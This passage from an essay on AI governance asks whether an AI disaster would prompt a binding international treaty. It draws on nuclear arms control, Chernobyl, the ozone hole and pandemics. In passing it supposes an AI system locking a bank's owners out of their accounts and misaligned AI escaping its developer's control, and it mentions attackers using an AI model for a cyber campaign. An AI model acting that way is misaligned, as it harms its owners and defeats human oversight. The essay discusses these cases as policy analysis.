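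People know about military AI, but it has arrived gradually and armies like it. An estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI to find targets. Language models made targeting five times faster, after earlier image-recognition models had already made it ten times faster. In Ukraine, ground robots carried out nearly 24,500 missions in the first quarter of 2026, and the General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. If the public sees robots being destroyed in place of soldiers, it will probably ask for more robots. Armed police robots facing a crowd in a rich democracy might cause outrage, but people could blame the police department rather than the companies developing the AI.

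The framework's examples of attacks on infrastructure are two older cases that did not involve AI. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but few people outside cybersecurity remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline reached only the company's billing systems, but the company stopped pumping, and Americans queued for petrol. Disruption to daily life left a deeper impression than technical skill did. AI's part in an attack may be fairly easy to detect, as it was in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, where the code changed too fast for a human to have written it. But each attack makes the next one less surprising.

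The framework is most convincing on backlash. When AI helps an attacker, the obvious defence is more AI. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's Claude model to do most of the work in a cyber campaign. After the campaign was disrupted, Anthropic argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. A pandemic would likewise strengthen the case for AI as a defence, as in the biological attack that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. This argument may well be right, since a government that paused AI while criminals kept their copies could leave its hospitals worse protected. The shock would then speed up AI development for good reasons. Under the framework, this could change if disruption lasted so long that people stopped believing in AI as a defence.

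The argument is weaker when the AI system itself caused the harm, as in the bank example. Companies could still propose AI monitors to watch AI agents, but it would be harder to persuade people to buy more AI just after an AI system had locked out its owners. The framework does not grade this kind of event, and leaves rogue AI, whether caught in the act or successfully escaped, for later work. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore covers misuse and military use, but not the shocks that would be most informative about misalignment.

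The framework's method also makes success look rare. If an event had a 70% chance of passing each of seven independent tests, it would pass all of them only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). The tests are not independent, since sudden events are often surprising. Some may also be unnecessary, since the discovery of the ozone hole helped to produce the Montreal Protocol without any visible victims. The framework lists an eighth criterion, whether a well-formed policy response is ready, but leaves it out of the grading because it does not depend on the event. On Kingdon's account, the outcome may depend mainly on that criterion.

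### Do rules for present harms help?

A response to fraud or chatbot harm might prepare governments for misalignment, or it might distract them. Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, argues for the first view. He thinks both factions need researchers who care about social effects, and policies that make any AI more beneficial. He advises emphasising near-term AI in many cases, because policymakers are more interested in it.

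Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) also call the division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separate four questions that the labels conflate: how capable the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Someone concerned about extreme risks may therefore have good reason to study today's systems. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) turn this into a political strategy in *Bridging the gap*. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing why it is right. For example, two people can vote for the same mandatory testing agency, one because they worry about biased hiring software and the other because they worry about deceptive superintelligence.

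Kingdon's work gives this view some support. He described "spillover", in which success in one field makes success in a neighbouring one more likely. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, reformers used the same arguments to push for deregulating trucking and the railways. An AI agency that had trained staff and legal powers, and regularly reviewed incident reports, could extend its work to neighbouring problems in a similar way.

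The opposing argument is that governments fix only the harm they saw. Once a law against deepfakes has passed, ministers can say they have dealt with AI, the legislators who cared most have used up their political capital, and the chance for further legislation passes. An agency created to enforce the law may also come to see AI safety as a matter of consumer complaints, because those are what it receives.

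Which argument applies depends on the details of the rule. A duty to report incidents helps with misalignment if it covers models that a company has not released, and much less if it covers only injuries to customers. Testing helps if the testers look for deception as well as offensive language. Neither reporting nor testing restrains a developer unless somebody can act on the results. The shared-foundations argument is therefore stronger for knowledge and skills than for restraint, which a treaty on misaligned AI would have to provide.

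### Iraq after September 2001

The response sometimes doesn't resemble the harm, contrary to the assumption behind both arguments. From 1997, American conservatives around a think tank, the Project for the New American Century, wanted to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. George W. Bush had campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy, and before September 2001 his administration was divided. Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld favoured using American power to topple hostile regimes. Secretary of State Colin Powell was more cautious, and others were thinking about Russia, China or domestic policy.

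Al-Qaeda's attacks had no connection with Iraq, although Bush repeatedly asked whether there was one. But the attacks made a general argument about hostile states and terrible weapons seem much more plausible, and strengthened the faction that had been making it. Officials also feared worse attacks. Exercises in which terrorists released smallpox in an American city had alarmed Cheney. Eighteen months after the attacks, the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

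An AI shock could work in the same way. A deadly misuse of AI might bring to power officials who mainly fear an AI takeover, even though the event was no evidence of one. It could just as easily strengthen those who want to beat China, who also have a proposal ready. The comparison with Iraq also fails at the third step, because the United States could invade without its rivals' consent but would need their consent for a treaty. Iraq is also only one case, and it is memorable because a faction succeeded. Most groups with a plan in September 2001 presumably never saw it adopted.

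The invasion also shows the risks of using a shock to advance a policy. The occupation went badly, and the war later damaged politicians who had supported it. The State Department had run a project to plan for Iraq after Saddam, but the Pentagon, which ran the occupation, largely ignored it. People who prepare an AI treaty to propose after a disaster will need allies in the departments that would have to carry it out.

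## History: how nuclear arms control came about and what it left out

People who expect an AI disaster to lead to a treaty usually have nuclear weapons in mind. The nuclear record is mainly evidence about the last three of the five steps: whether states respond jointly, whether their response restrains the larger danger, and whether it comes in time. Governments have opened many of their files, so historians can often tell what leaders feared and wanted after each shock, but not what would have happened without the shock. There was also only one Cold War to study. For these reasons, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, advise giving more weight to how leaders reasoned and reacted than to how things ended.

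### From Hiroshima to SALT

American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations, telling delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the plan came to a vote in December, which everyone understood as a veto. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957.

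By then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. On 28 February 1954 the United States tested one in the Marshall Islands, in a test known as Castle Bravo. The explosion was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and almost twice as powerful as the testers had expected, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of one of them.

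In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a treaty restricting missile defences and a freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

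| Shock | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, 1957 | 12 years |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | almost 23 years |
| Castle Bravo, February 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months |
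| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 5 years 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | SALT agreements, May 1972 | 9 years 7 months |

The only quick agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which did the most harm, led to no binding agreement for more than a decade. But both short and long delays can mislead us about what caused an agreement. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis only because diplomats had been working on one since 1958, and SALT came so much later that many other things could have caused it.

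### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1945 the first two of the five steps had already happened, since two cities lay in ruins and nobody doubted what had destroyed them. Within ten months, it was official American policy to hand the country's atomic bombs to an international authority at the end of a staged process. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that proposals that would normally look naive can get a serious hearing when a spectacular new technology arrives and ordinary politics seems to have failed. They also think the plan faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have saved it.

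One obstacle was the order of the stages, because neither government was willing to go first. Baruch's version began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know, which was how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty coming into force, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

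Inspections created a problem that no reordering could solve, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb project would also have learned where to aim an attack on Soviet factories. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their country's existence. China's refusal to let outsiders see its model weights, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe, is a similar problem.

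Neither government wanted the deal badly enough, either. Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up his own bomb project and Britain to restart the one it had paused during the war. Many American officials saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic power and expected their lead to last. An American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Hiroshima had shown governments both how dangerous the bomb was and how useful it would be to own one. An AI system that shut down a country's power grid might likewise show them both the danger of such systems and the usefulness of having one.

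American politics also hurt the international plan. President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Meanwhile, Congress was fighting over whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and the scientists who might have found the plan's flaws put far more effort into that fight. This supports the worry that working on national rules can distract from working on a treaty, at least when the same few experts have to do both.

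Because of this danger, several American generals and newspaper columnists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. A member of one audience recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, arguing for the same thing. The advocates of an attack were right that an arms race was coming, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that even limited strikes would probably have led to a general war.

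Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, focus on fairness, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will always object to a proposal that locks in one country's lead. China would object for the same reason to an AI treaty that froze development while American companies were ahead.

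### Fallout and the test ban

The test ban is the closest nuclear parallel to the question about AI, because public alarm about an immediate harm was followed by a treaty between rivals. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests were making anyone ill, although its own studies had raised questions about contaminated food. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively concluded that fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. Nobody could have identified the victims, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer. Like many AI harms, the harm from fallout built up gradually and was hard to attribute, and it became vivid only with the Castle Bravo test.

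The alarm gave leaders a reason to negotiate. President Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a pause in testing as a way to change that. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a ban on all tests.

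The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to ban all nuclear tests, mainly because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and later reduced its request to between 8 and 10. The Soviet Union usually offered three, and at one point none.

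The gap made a large difference to the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose there are 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. With 20 visits, each secret test has a 20% chance of being inspected, so if a country carries out ten, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With three visits, it is about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

US Air Force analysts had also greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Soviet delegates had correctly disputed the numbers at the time. With fewer earthquakes to sort through, fewer visits would have been enough. The correct figures might not have saved the negotiations, though, because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hated the idea of inspectors. He later wrote that they would have found his country "in a relatively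 weak position".

The pause in testing ended in September 1961. The Cuban crisis a year later renewed public fear of nuclear war and made both governments keener on a test ban, but it did not settle the argument about inspections. They eventually agreed on a limited ban that needed no inspectors, because other countries can detect most explosions above ground from a distance. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. President Kennedy and Khrushchev then exchanged secret messages, and Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June. The final negotiations in Moscow took only a few weeks, which fits Kingdon's view that a solution usually has to exist before the opportunity to adopt it arises.

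Both governments also had strategic reasons to sign. Kennedy wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading and was especially worried about China. Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China, which refused to sign.

Fallout therefore cannot explain why the treaty came in 1963 rather than 1955 or 1959. Fear of war, a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, and the decision to do without inspectors explain the timing better. Fallout does help explain which tests the treaty banned, but its influence is hard to separate from that of verification, because the tests that alarmed the public were also the easiest to detect.

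### What the test ban left out

The treaty moved testing underground. The counts below come from the table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. "Atmospheric" includes a few underwater tests.

| Tests | 1945–1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet, atmospheric | 436 | 0 |
| American and Soviet, underground | 134 | 1,177 |
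| French and Chinese, atmospheric | 4 | 69 |

The treaty largely succeeded in reducing fallout. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China never signed and continued to test there, China until 1980. The treaty did much less to restrain weapons development. The two superpowers carried out more than twice as many tests after 1963 as before, and their average rose from 30 a year to about 40 a year up to 1992. They never again came close to the 175 tests of 1962, but that was an exceptional year after a long pause.

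The United States gave up little by signing. In 1962, before the treaty, 57 of its 96 tests were already underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's military leaders, approved the treaty on condition that the White House meet their demands about further testing. The Soviet Union had to change more, since it had tested underground only twice. As Downs and colleagues use the term, the treaty was shallow for the United States and somewhat deeper for the Soviet Union.

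Nuclear arsenals kept growing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 25,540 American warheads in 1962, 28,133 in 1963 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, from the Indian disarmament group CNDP, estimates that the Soviet Union had 4,238 in 1963. Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* quotes an estimate that the world total reached about 70,300 in 1986. The American stockpile never exceeded its 1967 peak, so at least 39,000 of those warheads belonged to other countries, nearly all to the Soviet Union.

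The test ban met three of the four conditions for fit. It bound the states with the largest arsenals, they could verify it, and it took effect before a nuclear war. It failed the fourth because it hardly restricted the development of the weapons. An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Suppose that, after more break-ins like that of July 2026, the United States and China banned developers from testing AI agents on any computer connected to the internet. Outsiders would be safer, and they could report violations because they would notice the intrusions. But developers could keep training more capable agents on closed networks, and the public would have less reason to demand stricter rules.

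People usually reply that the test ban built trust and led to stronger agreements. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, says the treaty set the precedent for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, describes the hotline and the test ban as groundwork for those later agreements. This view has some merit. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on, among other things, the US expanding its own equipment for monitoring tests, so the treaty helped to produce the tools that a stricter ban would need.

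But progress on testing itself was slow. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996, 33 years after the first treaty. These dates fit Kingdon's warning that a weak law can close the window for a strong one at least as well as they fit the idea that the first treaty was a stepping stone. Governments also had other reasons to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT, so those agreements can't simply be credited to the first treaty.

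### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT

No nuclear disaster preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty served an interest that the superpowers had shared for years, and they could sign it without giving up any warheads. Hatz writes that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

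The Non-Proliferation Treaty can only partly explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today, so the treaty is often described as a triumph. But Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that it was weak in its early years. It lacked effective verification and would expire after 25 years unless members extended it. France and China refused to join, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel and South Africa.

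SALT also owed more to the balance of power than to any harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) traces how that balance changed. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States was far ahead and tried to stay ahead. From the early 1960s neither side could expect to win a nuclear war, yet both kept looking for an advantage with larger bombs, missiles that carried several warheads, and better defences. These made the balance unstable, and arms control began as an attempt to limit them. The United States was vulnerable even in 1963, when it had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, because the Soviet warheads were enough to destroy its largest cities.

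Verification had also become easier. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile launchers from satellites, so the SALT agreements needed no foreign inspectors. The agreements limited weapons that satellites could see, but both countries kept fitting each missile with more warheads, which satellites could not count.

Misaligned AI could make rivals vulnerable even if one of them was far ahead, because a system that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. This would help only if both governments believed it. Nuclear powers generally trusted that they could control their own weapons and feared the other side's. A government that thinks the same way about AI has a reason to develop it faster. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

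### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came late. START I, an American–Soviet treaty signed in 1991, nearly 46 years after Hiroshima, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Total Inventory* (2017) credits such treaties with many of the American reductions since 1967. By early 2018, the worldwide total had fallen to 14,485 warheads, according to an estimate quoted by Hypertextbook. The world got through the long wait for these cuts because launching nuclear weapons takes a human decision, and nobody started a nuclear war. A misaligned AI system might cause a catastrophe without any person deciding to.

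Much of this structure no longer exists. New START, the American–Russian cap on deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Inspections under it had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry removed the last treaty limit on the two largest arsenals and left both governments legally free to put more warheads on the missiles they already have.

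China, which never accepted such limits, is expanding its nuclear arsenal quickly. The American Foreign Policy Council (2026) cites Pentagon estimates that China will go from just over 600 warheads in 2024 to 1,500 by 2035. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that cooperation on nuclear weapons had collapsed but was still in the interests of the United States, Russia and China.

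The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, nine key states have failed to ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Verification is no longer the main obstacle. Burr and Montford reported in 2003 that instruments could very probably detect any test above one kiloton. Verification made agreements possible, but it didn't make governments want them. Even without the treaty in force, countries have largely followed the norm against testing. The United States last tested in 1992, and the Arms Control Association records no test by any country except North Korea between 1999 and the Association's latest review in October 2025.

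### How far the analogy extends to AI

The closest examination of the comparison is Hatz's review of 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The studies fall into four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz included only studies that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. The review therefore leaves out writers who dismissed the comparison without examining a case, though Hatz discusses their objections.

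Several of those objections affect whether harm could lead to a useful agreement. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so restricting it would cost far more. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra warheads are worth little to a state that can already survive an attack and strike back, whereas nobody has found a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. This makes it harder for a government to decide that it has enough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar argument.

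Another difference is that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies develop AI, mostly for commercial reasons, according to a roundtable report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026). The governments that signed SALT were limiting missiles they owned, but a government that signed an AI treaty would have to restrain companies that could lobby against ratification and move work abroad.

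The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be in detection. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

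Two works in Hatz's review disagree about how much this matters. Baker thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on the chips used for training and governments prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they note that chips give off no radiation and that anyone can copy a trained model once its weights are public. A chip treaty could therefore restrain the training of new models but would do little about those already in circulation. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the nuclear model may suit AI if the technology could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor.

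Everyone could see what an atomic bomb did, but many people consider the risk that an AI system will escape control theoretical or fantastic. Those who hope for a warning shot expect it to make the danger of AI just as clear. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that this would not be enough, because in 1946 the main governments agreed about what the bomb could do and still failed to agree on how to control it.

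A few of the differences favour international control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less. Advanced chips also come from only a few suppliers, although this advantage would shrink if future AI needed fewer chips.

Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful despite this, because three of its main uses don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapt to propose that rival states threaten to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. It provides warnings about what fails, including plans that lock in one country's lead. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, such as the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, which Emery-Xu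 and colleagues have revived.

These uses can help people decide what to prepare, but none gives a reason to expect a treaty after a disaster. One study in the review, by Ding, examines American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because explaining a safety device could expose secrets about the weapon it protected. Developers who wanted to help a foreign rival control its AI could face the same difficulty.

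## History: accidents, epidemics and crises in other fields

Nuclear arms control is a single case, so it cannot show which parts of its history would recur elsewhere. Accidents, epidemics and crises in other fields provide more cases. Some led to binding agreements, while others that were just as frightening did not. These cases are evidence about four of the five steps, from agreeing on the cause to acting in time. They reveal little about the other step, whether misaligned AI would give an early warning, because in each of them the shock had already come.

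| Shock | Harm | Main international response | Binding? | Delay | Larger risk, or only the harm just seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown, little radiation released | Safety reviews on request, 1982 | No | About 3 years | Larger risk, if invited |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Thinner ozone layer, no visible victims | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | 2 years 4 months | Larger risk |
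| Chernobyl, 1986 | Explosion, fallout across Europe | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 | Yes | 5 months | Harm just seen |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | As above | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Yes, but vague | 8 years 2 months | Larger risk, weakly |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Over 8,000 people infected | Revised health regulations, 2005 | Yes | About 2 years | Larger risk |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank failures, frozen credit | Financial Stability Board, 2009; Basel III, 2010 | No, but applied through national law | 7 months to just over 2 years | Larger risk |
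| Fukushima, 2011 | Three meltdowns | Action plan, 2011 | No | 6 months | Larger risk, voluntarily |
| Ebola, 2014 | Over 11,000 deaths | Reform of the World Health Organization's emergency work | No | About 2 years | Larger risk, weakly |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers infected | National reforms only | No | – | Mostly the harm just seen |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Over 7 million recorded deaths | Amended health regulations, 2024 | Yes | 4 years 4 months | Larger risk |
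| COVID-19, 2020 | As above | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Not yet in force | 5 years 4 months | Larger risk, weakly |

The fastest binding agreements only oblige states to warn and help each other after an accident. Binding agreements on a larger risk took about two years or more. The cases therefore support the third step (a joint response) more strongly than the fourth and fifth (a response that limits the larger risk in time).

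### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure made worse by operators' mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. Other governments studied the American reports, and some sent observers, but no treaty followed. The accident had harmed no other country, and the United States could correct the failings under its own laws. In 1982, the IAEA began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

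The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Neighbouring countries had lost time they could have used to protect people, and governments dealt first with this failure to warn other countries. They took only five months to adopt two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance (Flakus and Johnson, 1998, *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety*).

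Much of the work had been done before the explosion. The IAEA had drawn up guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984, and both Cold War blocs were already members. The notification convention was also easy to bring into force. Only three states had to agree to be bound, and it took effect thirty days later, on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's note to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

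Neither convention made reactors safer. The surviving reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one ran until December 2000. Governments adopted a convention on reactor safety only on 17 June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996, according to NEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Work on it had started in 1991. *New Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019) links the convention to the fall of communism and the risks of ageing reactors, so Chernobyl alone does not explain the timing. According to the preamble to the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), members commit to the application of fundamental principles "rather than of detailed safety standards".

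In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the top severity rating, the same as Chernobyl. Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and its reviews of national practice compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank. It also says that the nuclear safety convention cannot compel states to meet its standards.

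Switzerland also proposed a narrower amendment requiring older plants to meet the safety standards for new ones, but that failed too. Hans Wanner, the head Swiss regulator, said too many countries could not have ratified it "for domestic reasons", according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*.

One explanation for the different outcomes is that Chernobyl contaminated many countries, while Fukushima mostly affected Japan. But the proposals also differed. After both accidents, states were willing to exchange information but not to let outsiders control their reactors. In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, they accepted shallow duties and resisted deep ones. The AI equivalent of the notification convention would be a duty to tell other governments when a system escapes its developer's control. States might agree to that within months of a disaster,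 and it would help them respond to the next one. But it would fail the test of fit, because it would apply only after an escape and would not restrict the development of such systems.

The American nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by setting up its own inspection body. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it and began to review each other's plants, which may have done more for reactor safety abroad than either of the 1986 conventions. AI companies could review each other in the same way without waiting for a treaty, although a company could refuse to take part.

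### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a shock followed by an agreement that curbed the underlying danger. It limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every state has joined, and together they have phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

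By that time the United Nations Environment Programme had been holding talks for years. Governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the report, and the Montreal Protocol later added specific limits. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits, which would create a market for the substitutes it had worked on. CFCs were also only a small part of its sales. US Secretary of State George Shultz helped persuade an administration that generally disliked regulation to back a strong treaty.

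Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs had caused the ozone hole, acting on a well-supported theory about future harm. This is encouraging for people who worry about misalignment, because conclusive proof of that danger might come too late. But acting without proof was much easier because the main producer expected to survive the restrictions and perhaps profit from them.

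The protocol also began with modest limits and became stricter. The original text required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop production. Each round of cuts gave companies a reason to improve the substitutes, which made the next round cheaper. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no such effect, because the superpowers could keep testing underground.

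AI has no obvious substitute of this kind. A company that stops building more capable systems gives up the product its investors are paying for. The closest equivalent would be a method of training equally capable systems whose safety outsiders could check. Companies that mastered such a method might want governments to ban the alternatives, as DuPont could gain from limits on CFCs.

### From SARS to the Pandemic Agreement

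Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected more than 8,000 people over nine months in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 10% of them, according to UN News (2007). In May 2005, members of the World Health Organization adopted new International Health Regulations, which took effect two years later. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, called the regulations one of the most far-reaching changes in the history of international health law.

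The new rules went beyond SARS to cover any event that could spread disease internationally, whereas earlier regulations had applied to a few named diseases. They bound every member that did not object by a deadline, so they could take effect without dozens of ratifications. However, they had no mechanism for making states comply.

The Ebola epidemic that began in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, mostly in three poor countries. Critics accused the WHO of declaring an international emergency too late. The WHO reorganised its emergency work, but states adopted no new binding agreement. The number of deaths therefore doesn't explain why the responses to Ebola and SARS differed. SARS had spread quickly along air routes and reached rich cities such as Toronto and Singapore.

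COVID-19 was far worse than either. It caused 7 million recorded deaths, and Chatham House cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. In December 2021, almost two years after the WHO declared an emergency, its members agreed to negotiate a new pandemic treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Italy and Poland, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*.

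The United States had stopped taking part in the talks after President Trump announced that it would leave the WHO. It completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026. The US health department's announcement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026), blamed the WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic". The pandemic thus led most governments to seek more cooperation but gave one of the most powerful a reason to leave. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that some observers thought the American absence may have made the remaining delegations more constructive. An AI agreement could hardly benefit from American absence, because the United States hosts so many of the companies the agreement would need to restrain.

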